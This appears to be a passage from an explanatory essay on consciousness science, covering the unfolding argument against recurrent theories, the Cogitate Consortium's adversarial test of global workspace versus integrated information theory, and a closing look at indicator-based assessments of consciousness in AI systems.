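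Different starting points may also explain why each theory seems to do well in its own experiments. Cleeremans and colleagues discuss a database of 511 experiments on the four theories, up to mid-2025. The brain areas found in experiments supporting a theory tend to be the ones its supporters expected. An earlier study of such experiments found that only 15 per cent challenged a theory, and only 7 per cent were designed to test more than one. Cleeremans and colleagues blame researchers' habit of looking for confirmation. But they also say that the theories may not all explain the same thing, since the workspace theory is mainly about access and recurrent processing theory allows experience without access.

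A definition can exclude a theory before anyone tests it. In 2019 Doerig and colleagues argued that a science of consciousness must describe it by what it does. They pointed out that for any network with feedback loops, there is in principle one without loops that gives the same response to every input. A person with a loop-free version of their brain would therefore respond the same way in every experiment. They concluded that theories that tie consciousness to loops, such as recurrent processing and integrated information theory, are either false or unscientific.

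Usher, Negro and colleagues, in *When philosophical nuance matters* (2023), reply that the same reasoning would exclude many other theories. A gigantic table listing a suitable response to every input would produce the same button presses as a person without having a workspace. That reasoning holds only if button presses are all the evidence. Usher and colleagues also want to use brain activity and people's own experience, as most neuroscientists already do. Limiting the evidence to button presses is the kind of restriction that Crick and Koch feared from an early definition.

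### Two rival theories in one experiment

Supporters of the workspace theory and integrated information theory agreed on joint experiments, which have now produced results. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, including Dehaene for the workspace theory and Giulio Tononi for his integrated information theory, published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023). Both sides settled in advance which results would count against each theory. Researchers who favoured neither then collected and analysed the data.

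Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the results for the group, the Cogitate Consortium, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025). The 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, one at a time, for half a second, one second or one and a half seconds. The pictures faced left, right or forwards. In some blocks, participants looked for two particular pictures, such as one face and one object, and could ignore the letters and shapes. In others, they looked for a letter and a shape and could ignore the faces and objects.

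The consortium scanned 120 people with functional MRI, which shows where the brain is active, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which tracks the timing of activity from outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons. The researchers tested three predictions:

| | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Main results |
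|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | The back of the cortex, with nothing to gain from adding the front | The prefrontal cortex, at the front, as well | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but the front gave little or no sign of which way a face was turned |
| What happens while a picture stays in view? | Activity at the back continues throughout | The front responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it goes | Some sites at the back stayed active, and the front responded when the picture appeared but not when it went |
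| Which areas work in step? | Areas at the back, throughout | The front and the areas for faces or objects, briefly | The planned analysis supported neither prediction, though a later one found the brief link with the front |

In the patients with electrodes, a computer could tell from activity at the back of the brain whether they were looking at a face or an object more than 95 per cent of the time. Using activity at the front, it was right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. None of the 655 electrodes at the front showed the pair of responses that the workspace theory predicted. The most serious problem for integrated information theory was that activity in areas at the back didn't stay synchronized. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that neither central prediction was fully confirmed. The consortium declined to name a winner, and workspace theorists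 have published their own interpretation of the data.

The two sides managed this without agreeing on a definition. They chose pictures that participants could see clearly, and a separate experiment with a surprise memory test confirmed that people were conscious even of the pictures they could ignore. Nobody had to decide what to say about a Q that the volunteer couldn't name. Because the study didn't compare seen pictures with unseen ones, it couldn't show that any brain activity was special to consciousness. But if a theorist says a process is necessary for consciousness, its absence when people clearly see a face counts against the theory, whatever else "consciousness" means.

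Agreement on clear cases didn't remove every difficulty. The consortium counted the direction of a face as part of what people experienced, although the task never required them to notice it, so finding almost no information about it in the front of the brain was a problem for the workspace theory. A workspace theorist could answer that someone looking out for one particular face needn't be conscious of which way the others are turned. The same dispute arose over Sperling's letters, but it is harder to believe that someone can look at a single face for a second and a half without seeing which way it is turned.

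The experiments also tested each side's claims about where in the brain consciousness happens, not the central idea of either theory. If a prediction about the prefrontal cortex fails, a workspace theorist can look for the workspace elsewhere and keep the same definition of consciousness. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes later tests of the same theories, planned in monkeys and mice, which can't tell researchers what they see.

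AI systems raise the opposite problem. Developers can train them to talk about their experiences as people do, so what they say is poor evidence that they have any. In their 2023 assessment of such systems, Butlin, Long and colleagues, including Schwitzgebel, therefore used his method rather than report to define consciousness. They defined it as what most obviously distinguishes examples such as seeing a screen, hearing birdsong or having an itch from examples such as the brain's regulation of hormones or an address that someone remembers but isn't thinking about. They left open how experience is related to access, whether thoughts have a feel of their own, and whether consciousness could come in degrees or be indeterminate in some systems. Like Schwitzgebel, they gave a masked picture as a negative example, which is less neutral. They then drew 14 indicators, including global broadcast,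 from scientific theories and judged that a system with more of them is more likely to be conscious. They found no strong candidate among the systems of the time. Their working assumption that the right computations are enough for consciousness excluded integrated information theory, which their definition allowed. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), their 2025 successor paper sets out the method more formally and argues that researchers can extend it to theories that reject this assumption.
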